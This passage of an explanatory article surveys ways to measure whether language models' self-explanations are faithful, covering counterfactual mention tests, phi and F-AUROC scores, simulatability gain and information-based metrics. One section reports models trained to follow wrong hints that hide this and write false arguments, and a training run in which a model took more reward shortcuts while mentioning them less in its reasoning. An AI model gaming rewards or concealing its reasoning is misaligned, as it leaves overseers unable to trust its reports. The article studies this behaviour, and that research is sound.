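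The checker can also miss a mention. Siegel and colleagues searched for the inserted word or its stem, so an explanation that used "cheerful" for "joyous" would have counted as an omission. An omission is strong evidence of unfaithfulness when the factor has a large effect over many runs, comparable but irrelevant edits do not, and the checker recognises paraphrases.

### From "mentioned" to "faithful"

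Suppose a tester makes 100 separate changes to a model's inputs, and 20 of them alter the answer. The explanations mention 15 of those 20, along with 20 of the 80 changes that have no effect.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer unchanged | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The original counterfactual test uses only the first row, so the score is 15/20, or 75%. An explanation that repeated the whole input would score 100% without showing which changes mattered.

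Siegel and colleagues designed the correlational counterfactual test in 2024 to remove this advantage. It uses every change, whether or not the answer flipped, and measures the effect of each one by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the change. In one example, Llama 2 had to judge whether the horses pulling a carriage were scrawny, and describing them as "joyous" shifted its probabilities by 0.7. The test score is the correlation between the size of this shift and whether the explanation includes the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if it does not). A score of 0 means no linear relationship, and a positive score means the explanations tend to mention the words with larger effects.

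The test requires the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. The simplified version of 2025, called the phi-CCT, records only whether the top answer changed. For a table with entries a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the correlation becomes the phi coefficient:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For the example, this is (15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) = 800 / 1,908, or about 0.42. Other ways of explaining the same 100 changes give these scores:

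| Explanations | Mentioned, of the 20 that mattered | Mentioned, of the 80 that did not | Mention rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 15 | 20 | 75% | 0.42 |
| Mention 90% of changes at random | 18 | 72 | 90% | 0 |
| Mention everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | undefined |
| Brief | 10 | 2 | 50% | 0.58 |
| Thorough | 19 | 40 | 95% | 0.37 |

Explanations that mention every change get the highest possible mention rate, but their phi is undefined because the formula becomes 0/0 when the mentions never vary. Explanations that mention a random 90% of the changes also have a higher mention rate than the example, but their phi is zero.

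The two measures gave opposite results for the largest Llama 2 model. Its explanations left out 24.1% of the words that changed its answer on a set of commonsense questions, compared with 29.3% on a set of sentence pairs. But its correlational score was far lower on the commonsense questions, at 0.083 against 0.411, because its explanations there repeated much of the input whether or not it affected the answer.

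In 2025, Siegel and colleagues applied the tests to 75 models from 13 families. Across models and settings, phi accounted for 92% of the variance in the full correlational score, while the plain mention rate accounted for 9%. On every metric, models that were better at the tasks gave more faithful explanations, as did larger models within a family. However, the tasks were ordinary commonsense problems, which probably give an accurate model no incentive to conceal what influenced its answer.

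Phi is also biased toward brief explanations. Those in the table have the highest phi although they omit half of the changes that mattered. The bias is stronger when fewer changes affect the answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer. If the explanations in the example kept their mention rates of 75% and 25% but only 1.4% of changes had an effect, phi would fall from 0.42 to about 0.13, even though the explanations would be just as informative about any single change.

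Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another metric, F-AUROC, which depends only on those two rates. They asked each model for explanations of five different lengths and plotted one rate against the other. The score is the area under the outer edge of the points, and it ranges from 0.5 for no information to 1 for perfect separation. The example alone would score 0.75, no matter how rare the effects were. A model that could produce the brief, thorough and example explanations on request would score about 0.85.

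None of these metrics measures how the explanation uses the word. "The horses are joyous, which makes no difference" would count as a mention, and Siegel and colleagues concede that an illogical explanation with the right words would not lose points. Redwood Research had its judge apply a stricter test, in which the chain of thought had to both refer to the hint and rely on it. It did not count if the model argued against the hint or used it only as a final check. But a judge can only assess whether the text *appears* to rely on the hint. An explanation that correctly cites one factor may also leave out another that nobody tested.

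### Are the cited factors the ones that matter?

A tester can also start from the factors an explanation names and measure the influence of each. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to make a decision and pick from a fixed list the three factors that influenced it most. In one task, the models matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 attributes, to one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice.

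Pawar and colleagues gave every factor two scores, each based on three runs. The necessity score is the share of runs in which the decision changes when only that factor changes. The sufficiency score is the share in which the decision stays the same when the tester keeps that factor and hides or deletes the others. On both scores, high means strong influence, unlike the removal metric that is also called sufficiency, where a low score is good.

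In the adviser task, at least one uncited factor outscored the weakest cited factor in 57.6% of responses for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency. For the risky prompts, which offered fewer alternatives, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%. The adviser figures make the explanations look worse than they are, because they compare the best of 15 uncited factors with the worst of three cited ones, and with only three runs per score, some uncited factors will score highly by luck. The three cited factors had a mean necessity of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 of the three highest-scoring uncited factors, even though the researchers selected those three for their high scores. The models were therefore naming influential factors, but not reliably the most influential ones.

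The order of the cited factors was only a rough guide to their influence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the stated order had an average correlation of 0.35 with both the necessity and sufficiency scores in the adviser task. For the risky prompts, it was 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency. The two scores also produced different rankings of the cited factors. In the adviser task, the correlation between them ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models.

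As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of adviser responses that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% to 40%. The order of the factors did not improve as steadily.

### Counterfactuals written by the model

A model can also explain a decision by proposing a change that would reverse it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested these changes by giving the model the edited input in a new session, where the earlier request could not influence the answer. In their example, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a biology degree. To reverse the decision, it changed the degree to computer science. It then accepted the edited CV, so the explanation passed. Results varied widely by task, and the largest Llama 2 model's edits worked for film reviews but not for the other three tasks.

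This check shows that the whole edit reverses the decision, but not that every part of it was needed. Suppose the explanation were that the bank's model would have approved a 30-year-old with five times the income. That would be true, but the applicant could not tell from it that changing the age alone would reverse the decision.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tested whether the edits were minimal. The researchers built small datasets containing every combination of values for two to four attributes. In one, models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected a model's answer for every combination, so they could find the smallest edit that would reverse any given answer.

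Seven models asked for a counterfactual without further conditions usually gave valid edits, which reversed the answer, but on average only 2.89% were minimal, meaning the smallest change that would do so. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid edit every time, but its edits exceeded the smallest possible change by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest distance between any two entries on the three datasets. To get a house valued above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases.

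Asking for the smallest possible edit raised the share of minimal edits to 14.9%, but many edits no longer reversed the answer. On the income data, the share of valid edits fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. Unstable predictions do not seem to be the reason, since 91.4% of one model's failed edits on the income data failed under all 50 wordings of the question. These failures are more serious than the oversized edits, because each is a false statement about what the model would do.

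### When training changes what is mentioned

Training can change a model's behaviour without changing its explanations to match. In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they acknowledged using the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead. The reward depended on the answer, so the training did not encourage the models to admit they were using the hint.

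Google accidentally gave a model an incentive to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small run that was not part of any released model. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests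 that the penalty caused the drop.

If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those signs, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's explanations would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so anyone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the behaviour was becoming less common.

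## Does the explanation help an observer predict the model?

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. The observer, or predictor, can be a person or another model. Counting mentions shows whether an explanation names a factor, but doesn't measure simulatability.

In the case of the 67-year-old's loan application, a tester shows the predictor the file and the bank model's denial, then a second file that is identical except that the applicant is 40, and asks what the model will decide. Without an explanation, the predictor has to guess whether age matters. The tester then adds the explanation and asks again. If it cites age, the predictor will probably expect an approval, which is correct. If it cites low income, the predictor will expect another denial, because the income has not changed, and will be wrong. The tester can score the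 predictions by comparing them with the model's decision on the second file, without knowing the true reason for the original denial.

### From the explained case to new cases

In earlier simulatability tests of free-text explanations, the predictor guessed the model's output on the same input that the explanation was about. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) objected that the explanation may give the answer away, in which case the predictor can simply copy it. They also objected that a reader would need a new explanation for every input, although people want explanations largely to learn how the model will treat inputs they have not seen.

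They proposed testing counterfactual simulatability instead, in which the predictor guesses the model's outputs on counterfactual inputs. In one of their examples, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, which was correct according to the dataset. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said the opposite. A test on the original question alone would not have caught the inconsistency.

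Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it did not. They scored the rest with two metrics:

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions in C

C is the set of questions for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is the implied answer to question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so precision is the share of correct predictions. Generality is higher when the questions in C are more varied.

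On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it wrote them before answering and 83.9% when it wrote them afterwards. Chen and colleagues had expected explanations written first to be more precise, because the answer then depends on them, but they found no clear difference. When they forced models to justify answers the models had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the metric can detect a bad explanation. Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (0.012), while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388.

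A precision of around 80% is hard to interpret on its own. If the model usually gives correct answers, a predictor who knows the facts could do as well without reading any explanation.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. They wanted a metric that does not depend on a model falling for planted hints. Each predictor makes two predictions for every counterfactual input. For the first, it sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question. For the second, it also sees the explanation. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy, and Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) divides it by the room for improvement:

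NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanations, and A₁ is its accuracy with them. A score of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they made prediction worse.

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. If accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, NSG is 0.01/0.03 = 0.33. The second score is higher, but on 1,000 cases it represents only 10 extra correct predictions, compared with 60 for the first. It is also much less stable. If bad luck led to 5 fewer correct predictions in each test, the first score would fall from 0.30 to 0.275 and the second from 0.33 to 0.17. A high starting accuracy also magnifies losses. If accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, NSG is −0.15 when the starting accuracy is 80%, but −1 when it is 97%.

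Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG varies more when there is little room for improvement, and they advise evaluators to choose predictors and cases with this in mind. In their main results, average accuracy without explanations was between 64% and 75%, which left plenty of room. The normalisation still affected how models compared. Explanations from GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, raised accuracy by 10.02 percentage points, compared with 9.55 for the larger GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 had the higher NSG, at 34.7% against 32.8%, because predictors made fewer errors about it without explanations.

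### Choosing the neighbouring cases

The formula does not specify which counterfactual inputs to use. Mayne and colleagues took theirs from seven datasets. Three were medical datasets on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. The others covered employees leaving their jobs, personal income, the results of a bank's marketing campaign, and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group of people or another.

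For the six tabular datasets, the researchers grouped numbers such as age into ranges and turned each row into a short description. They paired each row with another that differed in at most two features, choosing these neighbours so that their correct answers varied. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each of the seven datasets.

Using existing rows avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that edits one concept at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Existing rows also let two features change together, so the test can cover interactions between them. Some cases still don't describe real people or events, because the employee dataset is synthetic and the researchers generated the car dilemmas with a program.

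### How much the explanations helped

The study covered 18 models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Five models served as predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over the predictors, self-explanations improved accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. These are the results for the smallest and largest models that the study tested in each family:

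| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
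| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Model size had a mixed effect on NSG. Among the six Qwen 3 models, NSG rose with each increase in size, but the highest score in the study belonged to Gemma 3 4B, the second-smallest of four Gemma models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%, well above the larger Opus. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that size matters little once a model is modestly capable.

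An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The definition does not require any predictor to have been right *without* the explanation, so the rates of roughly 5% to 15% probably include some explanations that failed to help but did not cause the error.

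Mean NSG also varied widely between datasets, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means an observer would have predicted its choices better without its explanations. In the income data, highly misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference. This does not support the idea, which the dilemma results might suggest, that models hide socially sensitive reasons.

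Some of the errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently from run to run is not perfectly predictable. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always picks the model's most common answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice the NSG achieved with the models' explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

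### The predictor's contribution

NSG depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. Explanations raised the accuracy of the three openly available predictors by 10.9 to 11.9 points. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were more accurate without explanations, gained 5.2 and 4.8 points. Normalisation narrows this gap but does not close it. Dividing these average gains by the room for improvement gives about a third for the open predictors and just under a quarter for the other two, although the figures for those two come from a smaller sample. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar pattern on yes-or-no questions: explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15.

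Mayne and colleagues reply that the ranking of models matters more than the level of the scores. Their five predictors' rankings of the 18 models had an agreement of 0.75, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Rankings from different sets of four predictors had an agreement of 0.95, but this is expected to be high because any two such sets share three predictors. The scores are therefore reasonable for comparing models under the same predictors, but saying "this model's explanations are 35% faithful" would mean little.

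Predictors can also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have scored 0.5. On several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. They reproduced many of the classifier's mistakes without being told anything about how it worked.

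Adding explanations changed few predictions, and their content sometimes seemed not to matter. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence *against* the person being a dentist. Predictors had the same average score, 0.712, with both methods.

NSG subtracts the predictor's accuracy without explanations, so an explanation gets no credit for what the predictor could already predict. A small gain could still mean either that the explanation contained little information or that the predictor did not use it. The predictors in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

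One remedy is to instruct the predictor to predict the other AI's behaviour and not to answer the question itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which adopts NSG, does this, but when Poché and colleagues explicitly told their predictors to simulate the classifier, scores generally fell. They recommend using more cases in which the explained model makes mistakes, and tasks that are too hard or unfamiliar for the predictor to solve directly.

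Hase and Potts (2026) applied a similar idea in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They kept only the generated questions on which the predictor and the explained model disagreed about the correct answer. A predictor that gave its own answer to these questions would be wrong about the model, so it had to use the model's chain of thought to predict correctly.

Hase and Potts then trained models to write chains of thought that made these predictions more accurate. Accuracy on the generated questions rose by only about 2 points. When the counterfactual inputs instead added or removed a planted hint, the training improved a combined measure of correct detections and false alarms by about 35 points. The improvement did not extend to hints against an answer rather than for one. It seems much easier to teach a model to report a familiar kind of influence than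 to state its criteria in a way that covers new questions.

### Cases that test something else

Some counterfactual inputs test the predictor's knowledge of the world. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a bee hummingbird and a pea would not balance on a scale, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The predictor must then guess whether the model would say that a pea balances a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but not what weight it would use for the bill. A predictor who knows that a bill weighs about 1 gram will expect the model to answer yes. If the model uses half a gram instead, the prediction will be wrong even though the explanation was faithful.

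Chen and colleagues accepted this problem and told annotators to follow the explanation where it applied and otherwise use their own knowledge, because finding out what the model believed about every new fact would have taken too long. Mayne and colleagues cite the hummingbird case as a reason to use close neighbours, which introduce fewer new facts. Their results fit this reasoning. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as they raised the maximum number of differing features from one to three to five. But the problem remains even with close neighbours. If the only change is that a person works for a private company instead of the state government, the predictor still has to guess what the model believes about pay in the two sectors.

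The choice of cases can determine which kind of explanation looks better. Like Chen and colleagues, Hong and Roth found little difference on yes-or-no questions between chains of thought and explanations written after the answer. Their later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used pairs of questions about the same passage. Chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. On Mayne and colleagues' datasets, by contrast, the explanations Qwen 3 models gave users were more helpful than their chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

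A likely reason for the result with passages is that a chain of thought often describes what the text does and does not contain, which helps with any question about it. Hong and Roth tested this by having the predictor use one model's chain of thought to predict a different model. Llama 3's chains of thought improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit did not require information specific to Llama 3.

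### Predicting without describing the computation

An explanation can let an observer predict every answer correctly without describing how the model reaches its answers. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver on a similar point about simulations. Craver's example is a slide rule, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, although most people do not multiply that way. Likewise, if everyone started work at the same age, an explanation citing years since first employment would let an observer predict the bank's age-based model perfectly.

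Drawing cases from real data makes this problem harder to detect. Among the 100 loan applications, low incomes were much more common in the older group, so many pairs of files that differ in age will also differ in income. For those pairs, the explanation "low income" will lead an observer to the right prediction for the wrong reason. Only pairs that differ in one factor but not the other can reveal the mistake. A dataset with strongly correlated features may contain very few of them. Editing a file can always create such a pair, but the edited file may describe an unrealistic person.

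Predictive explanations can also be incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a chain of thought may contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the answer but omit a hint that influenced it. Conversely, a complete list of a model's internal numbers describes its computation exactly, as Chen and colleagues note, but a person could not use it to predict anything.

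Mayne and colleagues defend prediction as a standard by arguing that users mainly want explanations to understand how a model behaves around a given input. The attribution method LIME rests on the same idea, since it fits a simple model that has to predict the original model's outputs for nearby inputs. In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues also distinguish explanatory faithfulness (whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning) from causal faithfulness (whether writing the explanation helped produce the answer). They measure explanatory faithfulness because they expect models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

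This is a good defence of studying explanations that did not cause the answer, but it does not rebut the slide-rule objection. A high NSG is evidence that explanations convey which inputs lead to which outputs. That may be enough for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. But an engineer who wants to predict how the model will behave on very different data needs to know more about the computation, because two procedures that agree on familiar cases can disagree on others. Hong and Roth are more cautious, and say their results do not show that self-explanations faithfully describe a model's internal process.

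### Do models know more about themselves than others do?

Perhaps any sensible explanation would help, whoever wrote it. When the model kept its answer, Mayne and colleagues' predictors wrongly expected a different one 17% to 39% of the time without explanations, and 12% to 20% of the time with them. An explanation might reduce these errors simply by making the original answer seem well supported.

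To test this possibility, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family of the explained model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with outside explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
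| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every family, even when the outside explanations came from stronger models, and the differences were statistically significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. In its explanation, GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low salary in an entry-level job despite her age and degree. In the neighbouring case, where the employee had a higher degree and had been there longer, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet again predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had its own explanation, and got it wrong when they had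 the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own decisions that an outsider could not get from their inputs and outputs. But the advantage is small: explanations from other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the NSG of self-explanations, so most of the gain does not depend on privileged self-knowledge. That part of the gain may still come from accurate explanations, because models that give the same answer may often do so for the same reasons. A test with false but plausible reasons for the same answer could help show whether the other models' explanations work because they give the right reasons or only because they reassure the observer about the answer.

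The source of the advantage is also uncertain. Most of the models reason before they answer, so they could draw on that reasoning when explaining themselves. The Gemma 3 models do not, yet they still had an advantage of 1.7 points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of introspection. That advantage shrank to 0.8 points when they included the smallest Gemma 3 model. Their online summary adds that models may instead have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. An explanation based on such facts would help a predictor just as much, but it would describe what the model usually does rather than what happened when it produced this particular answer.

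## How much information does an explanation carry about the decision?

Accuracy-based simulatability scores do not reflect the predictor's confidence. Suppose an explanation raises the probability that a predictor assigns to the model's actual answer from 55% to 95%. The predictor would have chosen that answer anyway, so its accuracy does not change, but the explanation still provides log₂(0.95/0.55) ≈ 0.79 bits of information about the answer. Information-based metrics average these gains over many cases.

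Counting files in a table was enough to find the mutual information for the bank's two remarks, which was 0.278 bits. But counting does not work for free-text explanations, because almost every one is unique. If the bank sent 100 applicants 100 differently worded explanations, each explanation would occur with only one decision, and the table would give the maximum of 1 bit even if the bank had assigned the explanations at random. Researchers therefore train a model to predict the decision from the explanation and test it on explanations that were not in its training data. The score then depends on that model as well as on the explanations.

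### Selecting the most informative words

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used mutual information to produce explanations rather than to score them. Their method, L2X, trains a selector that picks k features of each input as the rationale, for instance ten words of a film review. The user chooses k. The selector's objective is

max I(X_S; Y), subject to S ~ E(X) and |S| = k

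Here X is the input, E is the selector, S is the set of features it picks, X_S contains the values of those features, and Y is the explained model's output, whether or not that output is correct. When the model is wrong, a good rationale therefore consists of the words that best predict its wrong output.

L2X's objective scores the k features as a set, so the method can find features that matter only in combination. In one artificial dataset, the output depended on the product of two numbers, and neither number alone carried any information about it. L2X tied with two established attribution methods for best at finding the pair.

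Nobody can compute the objective directly for real text. A 400-word review contains about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of ten words. For each set, the calculation would also need the model's average output over all reviews that share those words. L2X replaces that unknown average with a second network, Q, which learns to predict the model's output from the selected words while the rest of the input is set to zero. This is a variational approximation, meaning that it replaces an unknown distribution with the closest match from a family that a computer can handle. It gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

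I(X_S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log Q(Y | X_S)]

H(Y) does not depend on which words the selector picks, so training only has to raise the second term, the average log-probability that Q gives to the model's output. The two sides are equal when Q's probabilities are exactly right.

The bank's remarks show how a predictor's inaccurate probabilities lower the measured information. After either remark, 80% of the files have the more common decision. A predictor that gives this decision a probability of 80% recovers the full 0.278 bits. From the same remarks, one that gives it 60% recovers only 0.146 bits, and one that gives it 99% gets −0.340 bits, because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

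L2X avoids searching through every set of words by giving each word a random weight close to 0 or 1 during training. Because these weights can vary smoothly, the selector and Q can improve together in small steps. After training, the selector scores all the words of a new review in one pass and returns the k words with the highest scores.

Chen, Song and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies film reviews. When the network received only the ten selected words, its classification matched the original more than 90% of the time. People who saw only those words agreed with the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly above an earlier figure of 83.3% for people who read full reviews. The first result comes from a removal test, so it has the same problem of unfamiliar inputs. The selector also processes the whole review before choosing words, so its choice could leak the network's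 classification.

### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an intercepted message that is encrypted. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. If the bank encrypted its denial notices, their mutual information with the decisions would stay the same, but applicants would learn nothing from them.

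The assumption causes another difficulty when a model always gives the same output for the same input. The input then leaves no uncertainty about the output, so an explanation cannot add any mutual information for a reader who already has the input, however much it helps that reader in practice.

V-information restricts the reader to a chosen set of predictors, called the predictive family V. For an explanation E and an output Y, the definitions are:

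H_V(Y) = inf E[−log f[∅](y)]

H_V(Y|E) = inf E[−log f[e](y)]

I_V(E → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|E)

Here, f[e](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to output y after seeing explanation e, and ∅ means that f sees no explanation. The symbol inf stands for the lowest average that predictors in the family can reach. V-information is therefore how much an explanation can improve the best predictor in the family. If the family includes every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

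The choice of predictor family can determine whether an explanation carries full information about the decision or none. Suppose a bank's fraud check denies every application that states a senior job with a low income or a junior job with a high one. All four combinations of job and income are equally common, and each explanation gives the applicant's job level and income level. A predictor that can check whether the two match is right every time, so the explanation carries 1 bit for a family that includes it. Suppose instead that the family contains only predictors that add a score for the job to a score for the income. A low income makes denial certain for senior staff and impossible for junior staff, so no fixed score for income works for both. The best such predictor gives every applicant a 50% chance of denial, and the explanation carries 0 bits.

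Unlike mutual information, V-information can be created by computation. For example, decrypting a message makes its contents usable. A chain of thought can therefore carry V-information even if the model derived the whole chain from the question. V-information also has a direction, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, so the amount from explanation to output can differ from the amount from output to explanation.

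A V-information score means little unless the evaluator states which family of predictors it assumes. If the explanations are for loan applicants, the relevant family would be people like those applicants. Researchers use neural networks instead, which may miss things a person would understand, or may use patterns a person would never notice.

### Information about the input and about the output

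Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, measure two quantities. Relevance, I(X;E), is the information an explanation shares with the input, and they expect it to be lower when the explanation contains made-up content. Informativeness, I(Y;E), is the information the explanation shares with the output.

They tested both on pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The explanations were either rationales that people had highlighted or free text that ChatGPT wrote after being given the sentences and the label. Both kinds explained the dataset's labels rather than a model's own decisions, so the experiment shows how the scores behave but not whether any explanation was faithful.

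To estimate relevance, Zhu and Rudzicz first used embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers. They then applied an estimator called InfoNCE, which works like a matching game. It takes N inputs and their N explanations and trains a function g to give high scores to pairs that belong together:

Î(X;E) = log N − L, where L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ g(xᵢ, eᵢ) / Σⱼ g(xⱼ, eᵢ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the function assigns to the right input for explanation eᵢ. With eight pairs, random guessing gives the right input a probability of 1/8, so the loss L is 3 bits and the estimate is 0. If the right input gets a probability of 1/2 each time, L is 1 bit and the estimate is 2 bits. Perfect matching gives an estimate of 3 bits, which is the maximum with eight pairs even if the texts share more information.

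For informativeness, the output has only three possible values, so V-information is more suitable. Zhu and Rudzicz trained one predictor on the explanations and another on random noise, and compared how well they predicted the labels. These are the results for two of the three embedding models, in nats:

| Embedding model | Explanation | Relevance | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rationale | 3.41 | 0.003 |
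| OpenAI | Free text | 2.88 | −0.002 |
| RoBERTa | Rationale | 0.061 | 0.011 |
| RoBERTa | Free text | 0.000 | 0.032 |

The scores in both columns depend heavily on how they are measured. The relevance of the same highlighted words falls from 3.41 nats to 0.061 when the embedding model changes. The informativeness scores are also implausibly low. With three equally common labels, a score could be as high as log 3 = 1.10 nats, and ChatGPT knew the label when it wrote each explanation, so a person could probably work out the label from many of them. One score is negative, which is possible for an estimate of V-information but not for V-information itself.

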